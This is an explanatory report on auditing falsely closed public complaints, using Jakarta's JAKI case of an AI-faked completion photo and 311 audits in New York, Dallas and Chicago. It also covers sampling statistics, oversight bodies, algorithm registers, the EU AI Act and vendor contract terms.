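Here p is the share of false closures in the sample, n is the number of visits, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 20 false closures in 400 visits, the interval runs from about 3.3% to 7.6%. If the city repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

| Visits | False closures found | 95% interval | False closures among 20,000 | Inspector-days at ten visits a day |
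|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% | 430 to 2,240 | 10 |
| 400 | 20 | 3.3% to 7.6% | 650 to 1,520 | 40 |
| 1,600 | 80 | 4.0% to 6.2% | 810 to 1,240 | 160 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many visits. The number of complaints hardly affects the precision, so 400 visits would work nearly as well in a city that closed 200,000 complaints a month. For most cities 400 is probably a reasonable compromise, since it keeps about two inspectors busy for a month.

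The city can then correct its resolution rate:

corrected rate = recorded rate × (1 − share of closures that are false)

Jakarta recorded a resolution rate of 97.8% for 2025. If 5% of those closures were false, the corrected rate would be about 92.9%, with a range of 90.4% to 94.6%. That is still high, but the share of complaints without a real resolution would more than triple, from 2.2% to 7.1%. About 9,600 of the 191,655 complaints that Surapati lists as resolved would not have been. Jakarta doesn't appear to have published a random re-inspection, so its true rate could be much better or worse.

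A city that only wants to know whether it has false closures can start with fewer visits. If 1% of closures are false, the chance of finding at least one in n visits is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 95% for 299 visits but less than 40% for 50. Finding none in 50 visits is therefore weak evidence of honest work. Finding none in 299 suggests that the rate is below 1%, but that could still mean almost 200 false closures among 20,000.

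The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which complaints are sampled, not for inspectors who misjudge a site or an office that disputes their findings. *Agencies Squabble Over Audit* (2004) describes such a dispute over complaints to New York's buildings department. The comptroller's office said its sample was large enough to project the results at 98% confidence, within 2.3 percentage points. A simple random sample could need more than 2,500 cases for that precision.

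The department objected that it couldn't show evidence of follow-up inspections because it had never received a list of the most urgent complaints in the sample. The comptroller's office replied that those complaints had come from the department, which had provided no evidence despite numerous requests. A larger sample wouldn't have settled this dispute. Auditors can avoid some of the argument by giving the audited department the full case list after the visits, with a photograph of each site and a deadline for objections.

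### Random visits and targeted visits

Random visits are a slow way to catch offenders. In the example, inspectors had to visit 20 sites for each false closure they found. They would find more by visiting sites with suspicious closures, such as those with a flagged photograph, a dispute from residents, or an implausibly fast closing time.

According to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI Finds Flaws and Makes Recommendations for Improvement* (2024), police closed nearly a quarter of 311 requests about illegal parking and misused parking permits in 20 minutes or less. Some may be legitimate, because a patrol car can be nearby, but an auditor would sensibly check these closures first.

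Visits to suspicious closures and visits to randomly chosen ones need separate counts, because the share of false closures among suspicious cases differs from the citywide rate. Suppose software flags 488 of 20,000 closures. Inspectors visit all 488 and find 110 false ones. They also visit 400 closures drawn at random from the other 19,512 and find 16 false ones, or 4%, which implies about 780 in that group. The city's estimate is 110 + 780 = 890 false closures, or about 4.5%. Combining the two sets of visits would give 126 false closures out of 888, or 14%, about three times the city's estimate.

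The random visits also show how many false closures the flags miss. In this example, nearly nine in ten false closures had no flag, so a city that followed up only on flags would not have found them.

### Districts and complaint types

Officials will want to know which offices are worst, but 400 visits are too few to rank them in detail. Jakarta has 267 urban villages, so each would get one or two visits. Even if the visits were split evenly among the five mainland cities, each city would get only 80. Four false closures in one city would then be a rate of 5%, with an interval of about 2% to 12%. A year of monthly samples would give 960 visits per city and narrow the interval to about 3.8% to 6.6%, if the rate stayed at 5%.

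The sample should also account for complaint type, because false closures may be concentrated in rare and difficult categories. If stalls and illegal buildings account for a tenth of closures, a simple random sample of 400 would include only about 40 of them. The city could visit more, as long as it weights each group by its share of all closures when estimating the overall rate of false closures.

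| Type of complaint | Closures | Visits | False closures found | Rate | Estimated false closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls and illegal buildings | 2,000 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 300 |
| Everything else | 18,000 | 200 | 6 | 3% | 540 |
| Whole city | 20,000 | 400 | 36 | 4.2% | 840 |

The citywide rate of false closures is 4.2%, or an estimated 840 out of 20,000 closed complaints. Dividing the 36 false closures found by the 400 visits would give 9%, which overstates the rate because half the visits went to a category with a tenth of the complaints.

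### Phoning residents instead of visiting

Calls take much less time than visits. At three minutes each, 400 calls take 20 hours, while 400 visits take 40 working days. A resident may also know something an inspector can't see on a dry afternoon, such as whether a drain still floods when it rains.

The weakness of calls is that many people don't answer. Suppose callers try 400 residents, 160 answer, and 16 of those, or 10%, say the problem is still there. Among all 400, the share could be as low as 4%, if the problem is gone for everyone who didn't answer, or as high as 64%, if it remains for all of them. The true figure is unlikely to be at either end, but the calls can't show where it lies. People with an unsolved problem may be more likely to answer, or less likely because they have given up on the city.

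To narrow this down, inspectors can visit a random 60 of the 240 sites whose residents didn't answer. If they find three false closures, or 5%, the city can estimate 12 in that group. Adding the 16 from the calls gives 28 out of 400, or 7%. Inspectors should also check some of the sites where residents did answer, since residents can be mistaken.

Callers should ask a factual question, such as "Is the rubbish still there?", because a satisfaction rating doesn't establish whether the problem was fixed. In 6abc's *Action News Investigation*, a spokesperson for Philadelphia's Streets Department said that it was consistently among the best-rated services in the city's 311 satisfaction surveys, but conceded that staff might sometimes close requests in error. In Dallas, 93% of people who called 311 were satisfied in 2025, according to the city manager's reply to the Dallas City Auditor's *Audit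 of Communications & Customer Experience/311 Service Level Agreements* (2026). But they give that rating straight after the phone call, presumably before anyone has repaired anything.

A survey that anybody can fill in can't replace calling a random sample, because people who are angry about a complaint are more likely to respond. For the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of 311 Service Request Process* (2026), staff distributed flyers through libraries, community centres, council members and social media, and received more than 100 responses. Several people called 311 a "black hole", and one suspected that the city had closed requests as completed without doing any work. The responses helped show what confuses people, but the audit rightly doesn't calculate a rate from them.

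### Complaints that leave no trace

An inspector who visits the site of a parking complaint two days later will usually have to record "cannot tell". The cars may have left on their own, or different cars may have taken their place. Noisy parties present the same problem. For these complaints, someone has to be watching the site when the office closes the case.

Investigators for New York's city council filed 50 complaints about illegally parked cars between May and July 2021 and waited at each site, according to Audacy's *NYPD ignoring placard abuse, falsifying enforcement*. In 14 cases, or 28%, the police claimed to have dealt with the complaint although no officer had come. In the other 36, officers drove past or glanced at the cars and did nothing. If the 50 complaints had been a random sample of all parking complaints, the 95% confidence interval around 28% would be about 17% to 42%.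 But the investigators chose where to look, so the result may not apply to the whole city.

The Department of Investigation, New York's anti-corruption agency, ran similar "integrity tests" with reports of misused parking permits. The police took no enforcement action in any test and didn't respond to half of them. The department recommended that officers supply an identification number, a photograph and a fuller explanation before closing a parking request. A photograph can be fake, as Jakarta discovered, but the number would at least identify the officer responsible.

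Waiting at the kerb limits how many complaints investigators can test. Ensari's *Eye in the Sky* describes a study that used public traffic cameras instead. Software monitored 21 cameras for five days, reported illegally parked vehicles to 311 and continued monitoring after each report. The police closed 291 of the resulting 558 complaints (52%) while vehicles were still parked illegally, and reported issuing 16 tickets.

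Vital City's *Why Does the NYPD Ignore So Many Parking Complaints?* reports that about 9% of the complaints were closed in less than a minute, the fastest in 14 seconds. No officer could have travelled to the street in that time, though one already there could have responded.

The 52% is not directly comparable with the council's 28%, because the council counted cases in which nobody came, while the cameras recorded vehicles still there when the complaint was closed. An officer may have come and decided not to write a ticket. The researchers also picked cameras with a clear view of places where parking was plainly illegal, so their reports weren't a random sample of the city's parking complaints. Officers from two precincts emailed the researchers to discourage further complaints, so at least some officers had noticed the reports and might have handled them differently from residents' complaints.

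Both groups reported real violations, which matters because invented complaints would send crews on wasted trips. Noise complaints are harder to audit this way because an auditor can't easily find a loud party to report. A city could phone a random sample of people on the evening they complain about noise, and compare each complaint's address with the location the officer's app recorded when the complaint was closed.

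The police response to the council's test shows that evidence alone resolves little. *NYPD Ignores Council Request for Info on Allegedly Fraudulent 311 Responses* (Streetsblog NYC, 2021) reports that by late October the police had not handed over the records the council requested on the 14 complaints. *Amid Multiple Investigations, NYPD Defends Its 311 Response at Council Hearing* (Streetsblog NYC) reports that the council's findings went to the police's internal affairs bureau. At the hearing, the police said they now closed the average parking complaint in under 90 minutes, an hour faster than the year before. This was a poor defence because false closures also lower the average.

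### Sampling the software's decisions

The software that sorts, merges and answers complaints needs a separate audit. Auditors should sample its decisions at random, including those with the highest confidence scores, because staff normally review only the low-scoring ones.

Suppose a city's software routes 16,000 complaints with high confidence and leaves 4,000 to staff. Reviewers who know each office's duties check a random sample of 300 of the 16,000 and find 15 in the wrong office. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%, or roughly 490 to 1,290 misrouted complaints among the 16,000.

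An audit's result can depend on what the auditors count as one complaint. In Dallas, when an office can't deal with a request, staff close it as complete and create a new one for another office, with a new deadline. The city's auditors followed one request for parking markings through four transfers. It took 25 working days instead of the expected ten, and the answer was that the property owner was responsible, yet the departments met four of the five deadlines. Auditors who drew single records at random could have picked one of the four that staff closed only to pass the job on, so they would need to follow the whole chain of records.

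The Dallas City Auditor followed requests from one transfer to the next, starting from 72 transferred requests, which together with their transfers came to 351 records. Of the transferred requests, 45% had no explanation for the transfer on file, although the sanitation department consistently gave one. The auditors picked the 72 by judgment instead of at random, so the percentage applies only to those cases. Transfers affected about 5% of requests. The transport and sanitation departments have promised clearer procedures by the end of 2026, and the code compliance department by the end of March 2027.

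Auditors can easily leave out merged duplicates. If they sample only the main record in each group, they can never select a resident's drain complaint that the software wrongly merged into a neighbour's. They should sample from every complaint received and check whether the merged reports describe the same problem. They should also look for duplicates that the software missed. In Chicago, staff said that the automatic merging frequently failed, so departments had to respond to each report separately.

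At the time, Chicago's crews had no "duplicate" label for closing extra reports of the same problem. Street and sanitation crews sometimes used "already completed", while building inspectors used "no cause", which made it look as if the problem had never existed. An auditor who took these labels literally would misclassify the closures. The office that runs 311 has agreed to work on adding a "duplicate" category.

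Auditors should also sample the replies sent to residents. Counting replies is easier than checking whether they are true. *Multnomah County Responsiveness to Phone and Email Inquiries* (2025), by the Multnomah County Auditor's Office in Oregon, reports that 80% of the county's public-facing offices returned phone calls and 87% responded to emails. To find false statements, a reviewer has to check a random sample of replies against the case records, and an inspector should visit some of the sites in case the records are wrong.

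### What city auditors have found, and what changed

None of the published audits described here seems to have combined a random sample of closed complaints with site visits. City auditors more often read files, interview staff and accompany crews. In Chicago, the inspector general's staff went out with crews handling street light, pothole, graffiti and sanitation complaints. Auditors can see how a crew works this way, but crews may work more carefully when watched.

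The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Health and Mental Hygiene’s Response*, which covered July 2011 to April 2014, describes how auditors accompanied rat inspectors and found that the recorded results didn't always match what they had seen. The department had also closed some complaints prematurely, including cases in which an inspector arrived and nobody was home. Scott Stringer, then the comptroller, said in WNYC's *Comptroller* that 160 of the cases had received no inspection.

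The health department objected that the auditors had looked only at inspections prompted by complaints, which were a small part of its work. That is a fair point about the department's overall performance against rats, but it doesn't help a resident whose complaint the department closed without an inspection.

One of the comptroller's recommendations was that the health department stop closing complaints after a single failed attempt to get in, according to BK Reader's *As Number of Rats Complaints in NYC Grows, Health Department Response Worsens*. The department apparently took the advice. When auditors revisited the subject for the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Health and Mental Hygiene’s Response* (2021), the department required two attempts, and its records showed that inspectors had made both, with a few exceptions.

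Other problems remained in 2021. The auditors examined 50 properties that had failed a follow-up inspection and found that the department had not assessed nine of them for a possible clean-up within its own limit of 90 working days. It had closed five of the nine without ever assessing them. Those five are 10% of the sample, but if the sample was random, the interval would run from about 4% to 21%. The department replied that such assessments were only a small part of its work. The comptroller answered that these were the properties where the department's own inspectors had found severe conditions.

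The same audit shows why an average isn't enough to establish that every inspector is being supervised. Supervisors were supposed to check each inspector's work at least once a month, but the auditors found that some inspectors went a month without a check. The department pointed to more than 6,600 checks on 55 inspectors in a year, an average of about ten per inspector per month, and attributed the missed months to leave and training days.

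In Missouri, the Kansas City Office of the City Auditor recommended a more consistent meaning for "closed" after finding that 455 of the cases closed in May 2014 had gone to more than one work group. Staff at the 311 centre later began to review closed requests, and the city says they reopen any with incomplete work under the original date. The city had carried out the auditor's other four recommendations by July 2015, but its progress report for December 2018 still listed the recommendation about "closed" as in progress (City of Kansas City, Missouri, 2018).

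## Oversight from outside the complaint office

A random audit needs someone with the authority to order it and no reason to hide the result. In many American cities that person is the city auditor. Jakarta has no such office, though Indonesia's national audit board can examine the city's spending and performance. The other bodies in the table can each check part of the work.

| Body | Access to records | Power to compel change | Independence from the governor | What usually prompts it |
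|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Wide, from inside the administration | Recommends sanctions that others impose | Low | An order, a misconduct complaint or routine monitoring |
| Provincial council | Can question officials and ask for documents | Approves the budget and can open an inquiry | High on paper, lower if the governor's allies have a majority | News and constituents |
| City auditor (as in the US) | Usually wide | Recommends changes and reports on progress | High if elected or chosen by the council | A yearly plan |
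| Ombudsman | Can demand documents and summon officials | Makes recommendations and can publicise a refusal | High, as a national body | A complaint the agency has failed to resolve |
| Press | Leaks, interviews and information requests | Only publicity | High | A viral post or a tip |
| Residents | Their own complaint and the street itself | Can complain again, or vote | High | A problem near home |

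The Inspectorate has the best access but is the least independent. Jakarta's 2024 regulation on complaints makes the governor responsible for supervising complaint handling and assigns the technical work to the Inspectorate, which reports the results of special examinations to the governor. Misconduct complaints against agency heads and others of that rank go to a ministry's inspectorate instead. The head of the Government Affairs Bureau presumably holds that rank, so a resident who blamed the bureau head for the Kalisari approval would have had to rely on national officials.

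The governor also influences what the Inspectorate examines. He ordered the Kalisari examination on 6 April, according to Okezone's *Kasus Foto AI di JAKI, Pramono* (2026). The Inspectorate finished by the next day, although the regulation allows 45 working days for a special examination. An order from the governor gets quick results but is a poor way to start an examination of his own secretariat, where the verifiers work.

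### What could each have found before the post?

Santo dates the false closure to 4 April, and the governor was answering questions about it by 6 April. No quarterly review or council hearing could have caught the picture in two days. But the governor later said the same person had been responsible for earlier cases, and there was more time to catch those.

The Inspectorate had joined the monitoring of complaints in 2025. Under the regulation, officials must review three measures at least every three months: the share of complaints completed, the average time taken and the quality of the follow-up. False closures improve the first two measures. A review of quality could have exposed them if it included site visits, but the city doesn't appear to have published how it measures quality. Suciati (2026), in *Governor Pram to Brief PPSU Personnel on Handling JAKI Reports*, quotes the governor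 as saying that his administration tracks JAKI reports every day, but he was talking about the number of reports, which doesn't show whether anybody did the work.

Under the regulation, the yearly summary of complaints goes to the governor, not to the council, but the council could have asked how many closures the bureau rejected each month and how many sites its staff visited. The monthly rejection figures might have shown the council that verifiers were approving nearly everything. Council member Kevin Wu called for heavy sanctions on 6 April in response to the resident's post, but sanctions deal with the people already caught.

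An auditor who visited 400 random sites a month would have had about a 2% chance of checking any particular closure from January to March, so the audit would probably have missed any one of the worker's earlier false replies. It could still have shown that Jakarta had a problem with false closures, enough to justify closer checks.

The resident could have gone to the Ombudsman, which normally expects people to try the responsible agency first. He had already tried the urban village and JAKI, according to the post quoted in JPNN's *Warganet Kesal, Adukan Parkir Liar di Aplikasi JAKI Malah Dibalas AI* (2026). But taking a case to the Ombudsman would have taken far longer than posting on Threads.

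The post also shows that the urban village already had a warning. If the platform had recorded that earlier report, a second complaint about the same street could have triggered another field inspection before it was closed. The city seems to have recognised part of the problem. Its response to the scandal included special guidance on repeated complaints, according to Jawa Pos' *Viral Kelurahan Kalisari Tindak Lanjut Aduan Pakai AI*.

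Reporters could have found false closures by visiting the sites of some closed complaints, as reporters in Kolkata did. But they would have needed addresses, and Jakarta hides much of the detail in complaints to protect the people who make them.

### A WhatsApp line for suspected fakes

On 7 April, the city opened a channel for reporting manipulated follow-ups, according to VOI's *DKI Provincial Government Opens Channel for Complaints of JAKI Manipulation* (2026). It accepts WhatsApp messages about AI-made evidence and other cheating. The channel may not be entirely new, because an older slide deck, Jakarta Smart City's *Paparan Pengelolaan Aduan Warga Jakarta*, lists the same telephone number as an ordinary text-message channel for complaints.

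The communications agency announced the line and runs JAKI through one of its units. The agency is independent of the urban villages, so it may handle a report about one of them well, but it has less reason to publicise a weakness in its own platform or an error by a bureau it works with every day. The city could automatically send a copy of each report to the Inspectorate and publish how many reports it received, how many it confirmed and how many complaints it reopened. The city doesn't appear to have published any of these figures.

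Jakarta already had a whistleblowing system that sends reports of misconduct by officials to the Inspectorate. The regulation lets anonymous reports proceed if they contain enough information. But before opening a special examination, the Inspectorate needs facts that include who committed the violation, how they did it and the value of the loss. A resident who sees that the cars are still there can't know who edited the picture, and the loss from a blocked pavement is hard to value. For suspected fakes, the complaint number and a new photograph should be enough to start a check.

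Staff may know more than residents, because a worker may see a colleague make the fake picture or hear a supervisor ask for it. The regulation's definition of employees includes people who receive wages from the city budget, which should cover the maintenance crews. An employee who reports misconduct can receive confidentiality, legal help or a transfer. However, officials deciding on protection against retaliation also consider whether the employee took part in the misconduct. A worker who uploaded a fake on a supervisor's orders might therefore stay silent, although he would be the best witness. The city could promise a lighter penalty to anyone who, before an investigation begins, reports an order to fake evidence.

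### The Ombudsman's warning about slow responses

On 7 August 2026 Fikri Yasin, a member of the national Ombudsman, told Jakarta's agencies to respond to complaints faster. According to Nelfira (2026), in *Era Digital Menuntut Kecepatan, Ombudsman Ingatkan OPD DKI Soal Respons Aduan*, he warned that unanswered reports could pile up and become hard to control. He also said the governor might hear about a problem from residents before the responsible officials did.

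Delay is a reasonable concern. According to *Apresiasi Peningkatan Pelayanan Publik, Ombudsman RI Temui Pemprov DKI Jakarta* (Istiamuji, 2026), it was the most common fault in the reports that the Ombudsman's Jakarta office had received by mid-2026. But those reports mostly concerned land, education and administrative services. For a parking complaint, more pressure for speed could encourage the early closures that Kalisari made notorious. Nelfira's article doesn't mention any warning about false evidence. It would have been safer to ask for faster first replies, honest completion dates and a count of reopened complaints.

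The speech opened an assessment of Jakarta's services that runs until November. Istiamuji lists education, health, civil registration and the police among the services being assessed, but does not mention complaint handling. Jakarta reached the top category in the previous assessment, for 2025. A city can get a good overall grade while falsely closing complaints, unless the assessors visit the sites of closed complaints.

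The Ombudsman is also small compared with the city's complaint system. Ombudsman RI (2026) reports that its Jakarta office settled 333 reports in 2025, nearly 38% above its target. That total covers Jakarta and five neighbouring cities and regencies. Jakarta alone received 195,988 complaints through its own channels that year, or almost 590 for every report the office settled. By mid-2026 the office had received another 566 reports. It can't re-examine many pothole complaints, but it could investigate why a city office keeps closing the same kind of complaint without doing the work.

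Indonesia's 2008 Ombudsman law requires officials to carry out the Ombudsman's recommendations. The Ombudsman can publicise a refusal and report it to parliament and the president, but compliance still depends on other people. In their study of school uniform purchases in Yogyakarta, *Pengawasan Ombudsman Republik Indonesia Perwakilan Daerah Istimewa Yogyakarta Terhadap Laporan Maladministrasi*, Salsabillah and Widyaningtyas (2026) conclude that public pressure and cooperation with internal inspectorates are key to strengthening the recommendations. In Jakarta, the relevant inspectorate reports to the governor.

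The Ombudsman doesn't report to him, but in July it asked his administration to help provide facilities for its Jakarta office. A few weeks later it began assessing that administration. An overseer is in a stronger position if its office equipment comes from the national budget, though the request doesn't show that the assessment will be lenient.

### Public lists of software

An outside body can't examine a city's software if it doesn't know the software exists. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of algorithms in 2020, and the Dutch government followed with a national one in December 2022. An entry typically gives the tool's purpose, the data it uses, the human checks on it and a contact. Public bodies fill in the entries themselves, and the national register was voluntary when it began.

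Amsterdam's entry on its complaint sorter is unusually useful because it gives the method, an accuracy score and the confidence threshold. But it leaves out the share of reports that staff later reassign, which would show how well the tool works in practice.

New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they used in the previous calendar year, including each tool's purpose, the kind of data it uses and any supplier's role. The law covers tools that help make decisions with a material effect on the public. Software that picks which complaint a crew handles first should qualify, but it is less clear whether a chatbot that only answers questions does. Because each report covers the previous year, a tool introduced in January could be in use for more than a year before the public sees it listed.

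A register or yearly report would not have listed the image generator used to make the Kalisari picture, because the city never bought or approved it. Registers and reports help only with software the city knows it is using, so the city needs rules for staff and checks on their evidence to deal with anything else.

### Which complaint tools does the EU AI Act cover?

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, defined largely by their purpose. The Act applies in Amsterdam but not to Jakarta's own use of AI. Most software for ordinary complaints falls outside the high-risk class, although a city has to check each use.

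| Tool | Likely position under the Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting pothole reports or finding duplicates | Not high-risk | Not on the list of high-risk uses |
| Chatbot that explains how to complain | Not high-risk, but users must know it is AI | It interacts directly with people |
| Ranking emergency calls or dispatching ambulances | High-risk | The list names this use |
| Deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits | High-risk | The list names this use |
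| Scoring field workers' photographs to rate the workers | Probably high-risk | The list includes monitoring and evaluating workers |

The EU's AI Act treats emergency calls differently from ordinary complaints because a house fire can't wait a day, as a pothole report sent to the wrong department usually can. The distinction can be awkward for a complaint platform that also receives reports of fires, as Jakarta's does. In an EU city, software on such a platform would probably stay outside the high-risk class if it simply showed people reporting a fire the emergency number, but it would be high-risk if it decided how soon the fire brigade should come.

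A city may not expect the last row to apply to an image detector. The detector probably isn't high-risk if verifiers use its scores only to choose sites for inspection, but it probably is if managers use them to assess or discipline workers. A city that changes a tool's purpose can also take on duties that would otherwise belong to the supplier. The city should therefore put the purpose in writing before staff see any scores.

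The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and information about accuracy. Public authorities also have to register their use of most such systems, and many must first assess the effects on people's rights. These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as emergency calls, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

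A separate duty to disclose chatbots has applied since 2 August 2026. The supplier must design the chatbot so that people learn, by the time they first use it, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty doesn't require the supplier to publish the chatbot's error rate, so a chatbot that gave landlords wrong information about the law could comply. It probably doesn't apply to a letter that software drafts and an officer checks and sends, because the resident isn't dealing with the software directly.

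### Do registers and disclosure change conduct?

No one seems to have measured whether a city's complaint software improved after the city listed it in a register. The best available evidence, which comes from related rules, is discouraging.

Since 2023, New York employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The rest may not have broken the law, because it gives employers a lot of discretion over whether their tools count. But a job applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignored the rule. A voluntary register has the same weakness, since a missing entry could mean that a city has no such software or that nobody filled in the form.

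The MyCity chatbot is a less direct test. New York already had its yearly reporting law when the chatbot launched, but reporters were the ones who exposed its wrong answers. Their coverage had an effect only slowly, as the city kept the chatbot online for almost two more years.

A defender of registers could reply that their main effect comes before publication. An official who has to name a tool's owner and describe its human checks may discover that it has no owner and no checks, and fix this without anyone outside noticing. This effect is plausible but would be hard to measure. It also requires little work, since an entry for a complaint sorter might take a few days to write.

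Disclosure probably works better when somebody has to follow it up. In Kansas City, published progress reports showed the public which of the auditor's 311 recommendations the city had carried out, and which one was still unfinished years later. A register could do the same if each entry included test results, a date for the next test and the name of an outside body that would ask for that test.

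### What to put in a vendor's contract

An auditor may have the legal right to inspect a city's records but be unable to get the ones it needs because they belong to a supplier. The city should settle auditors' access before it signs the contract, when it has the most bargaining power. Amsterdam has published standard clauses for buying algorithmic systems, and the EU has model clauses for AI purchases, including a lighter set for systems that aren't high-risk.

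The first requirement for oversight is a log in which the supplier records, for every complaint, the input, the software's decision and confidence score, the model version and any correction by staff. The version is easy to forget, but without it staff might blame the weather or a new category of complaint for mistakes caused by a model update. For example, if an update in March raised the share of misrouted complaints from 5% to 9% (invented figures), a city whose software routes 16,000 complaints a month would have 640 more mistakes each month.

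The city should own its logs and be able to export them in an ordinary file format, or it could lose its evidence when it changes supplier. It should keep the logs at least until residents can no longer reopen or challenge a complaint. The EU AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is a sensible minimum for other tools too.

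The software should be tested on the city's own complaints, including rare categories and different districts. A supplier's overall accuracy figure from another city is weak evidence of how well its software handles Jakarta's street names. The contract should require a new test before any major update and let the city return to the old version if the new one does worse. The city also needs the right to publish the results, because suppliers often treat them as trade secrets.

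The contract has to define an error and set a deadline for reporting it. A supplier might have one working day to report a fault that closes complaints or sends residents false information, and a month to report minor ones. The supplier should also report faults that other customers find in the same product. Otherwise each city has to discover them through its own residents.

Audit access should extend beyond the department that bought the tool to the Inspectorate, the council's advisers and any outside auditor the city appoints. Suppliers may object that inspection would expose their code. Auditors can often avoid this by running their own test cases through the software and checking the logs. They would need access to the code only if those tests left a serious fault unexplained. If a supplier refuses even the tests, the city has to rely on the supplier's word that the tool is accurate.

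Jakarta builds much of its complaint software through its own agency, Jakarta Smart City. The city can't sue that agency for breach of contract, so the regional secretary would have to impose equivalent duties by decree and give the Inspectorate direct access to the logs.

### How much should a city publish about each complaint?

Public case data let outsiders run checks that the city hasn't thought of or doesn't want. Liu and colleagues needed individual reports to show which New York neighbourhoods waited longest. If Jakarta published the opening and closing times of every complaint, a reporter could look for complaints that an office had closed too quickly to have done the work.

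The same data can put complainants in danger. JAKI has hidden their details by default since 2020, but a report can still reveal who sent it. The Kalisari resident had already argued with the cars' owners, who could probably have guessed that he sent the report even without seeing his name. A photograph taken from an upstairs window also shows which house it came from. People who complain about a neighbour's stall or illegal building face the same risk, and they may stop complaining if the city publishes too much.

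A city could publish each complaint's category, office, dates, status and approximate location, such as the street or a 200-metre square. It should leave out the resident's description and original photograph unless the resident agrees to share them, and blur faces and number plates in the completion photograph. For sensitive categories in small areas, it could publish monthly totals instead. Auditors would still get both photographs and the exact location under a duty of confidentiality, because they need the exact location to inspect the site.

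Jakarta goes further in its regulation and asks complainants to keep their complaints confidential from everyone except the officials handling them. Those who don't can lose their right to legal protection, though the rule doesn't remove their separate right to have the city keep their identity confidential. The Kalisari resident had little to lose under this rule because, among members of the public, the regulation mainly protects those who report misconduct. But a resident who reports a faked photograph is reporting misconduct, and she could lose protection by posting it online, which is how Jakarta learned about Kalisari.

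Confidentiality makes sense while the Inspectorate is gathering evidence, because a suspect who reads about the case could delete files. That is a poor reason to silence someone whose complaint the city has already closed. According to Istiamuji, the governor told the Ombudsman in July that he would rather have the public watching him than one person. He could act on that by letting residents publish their own closed complaints without losing protection.
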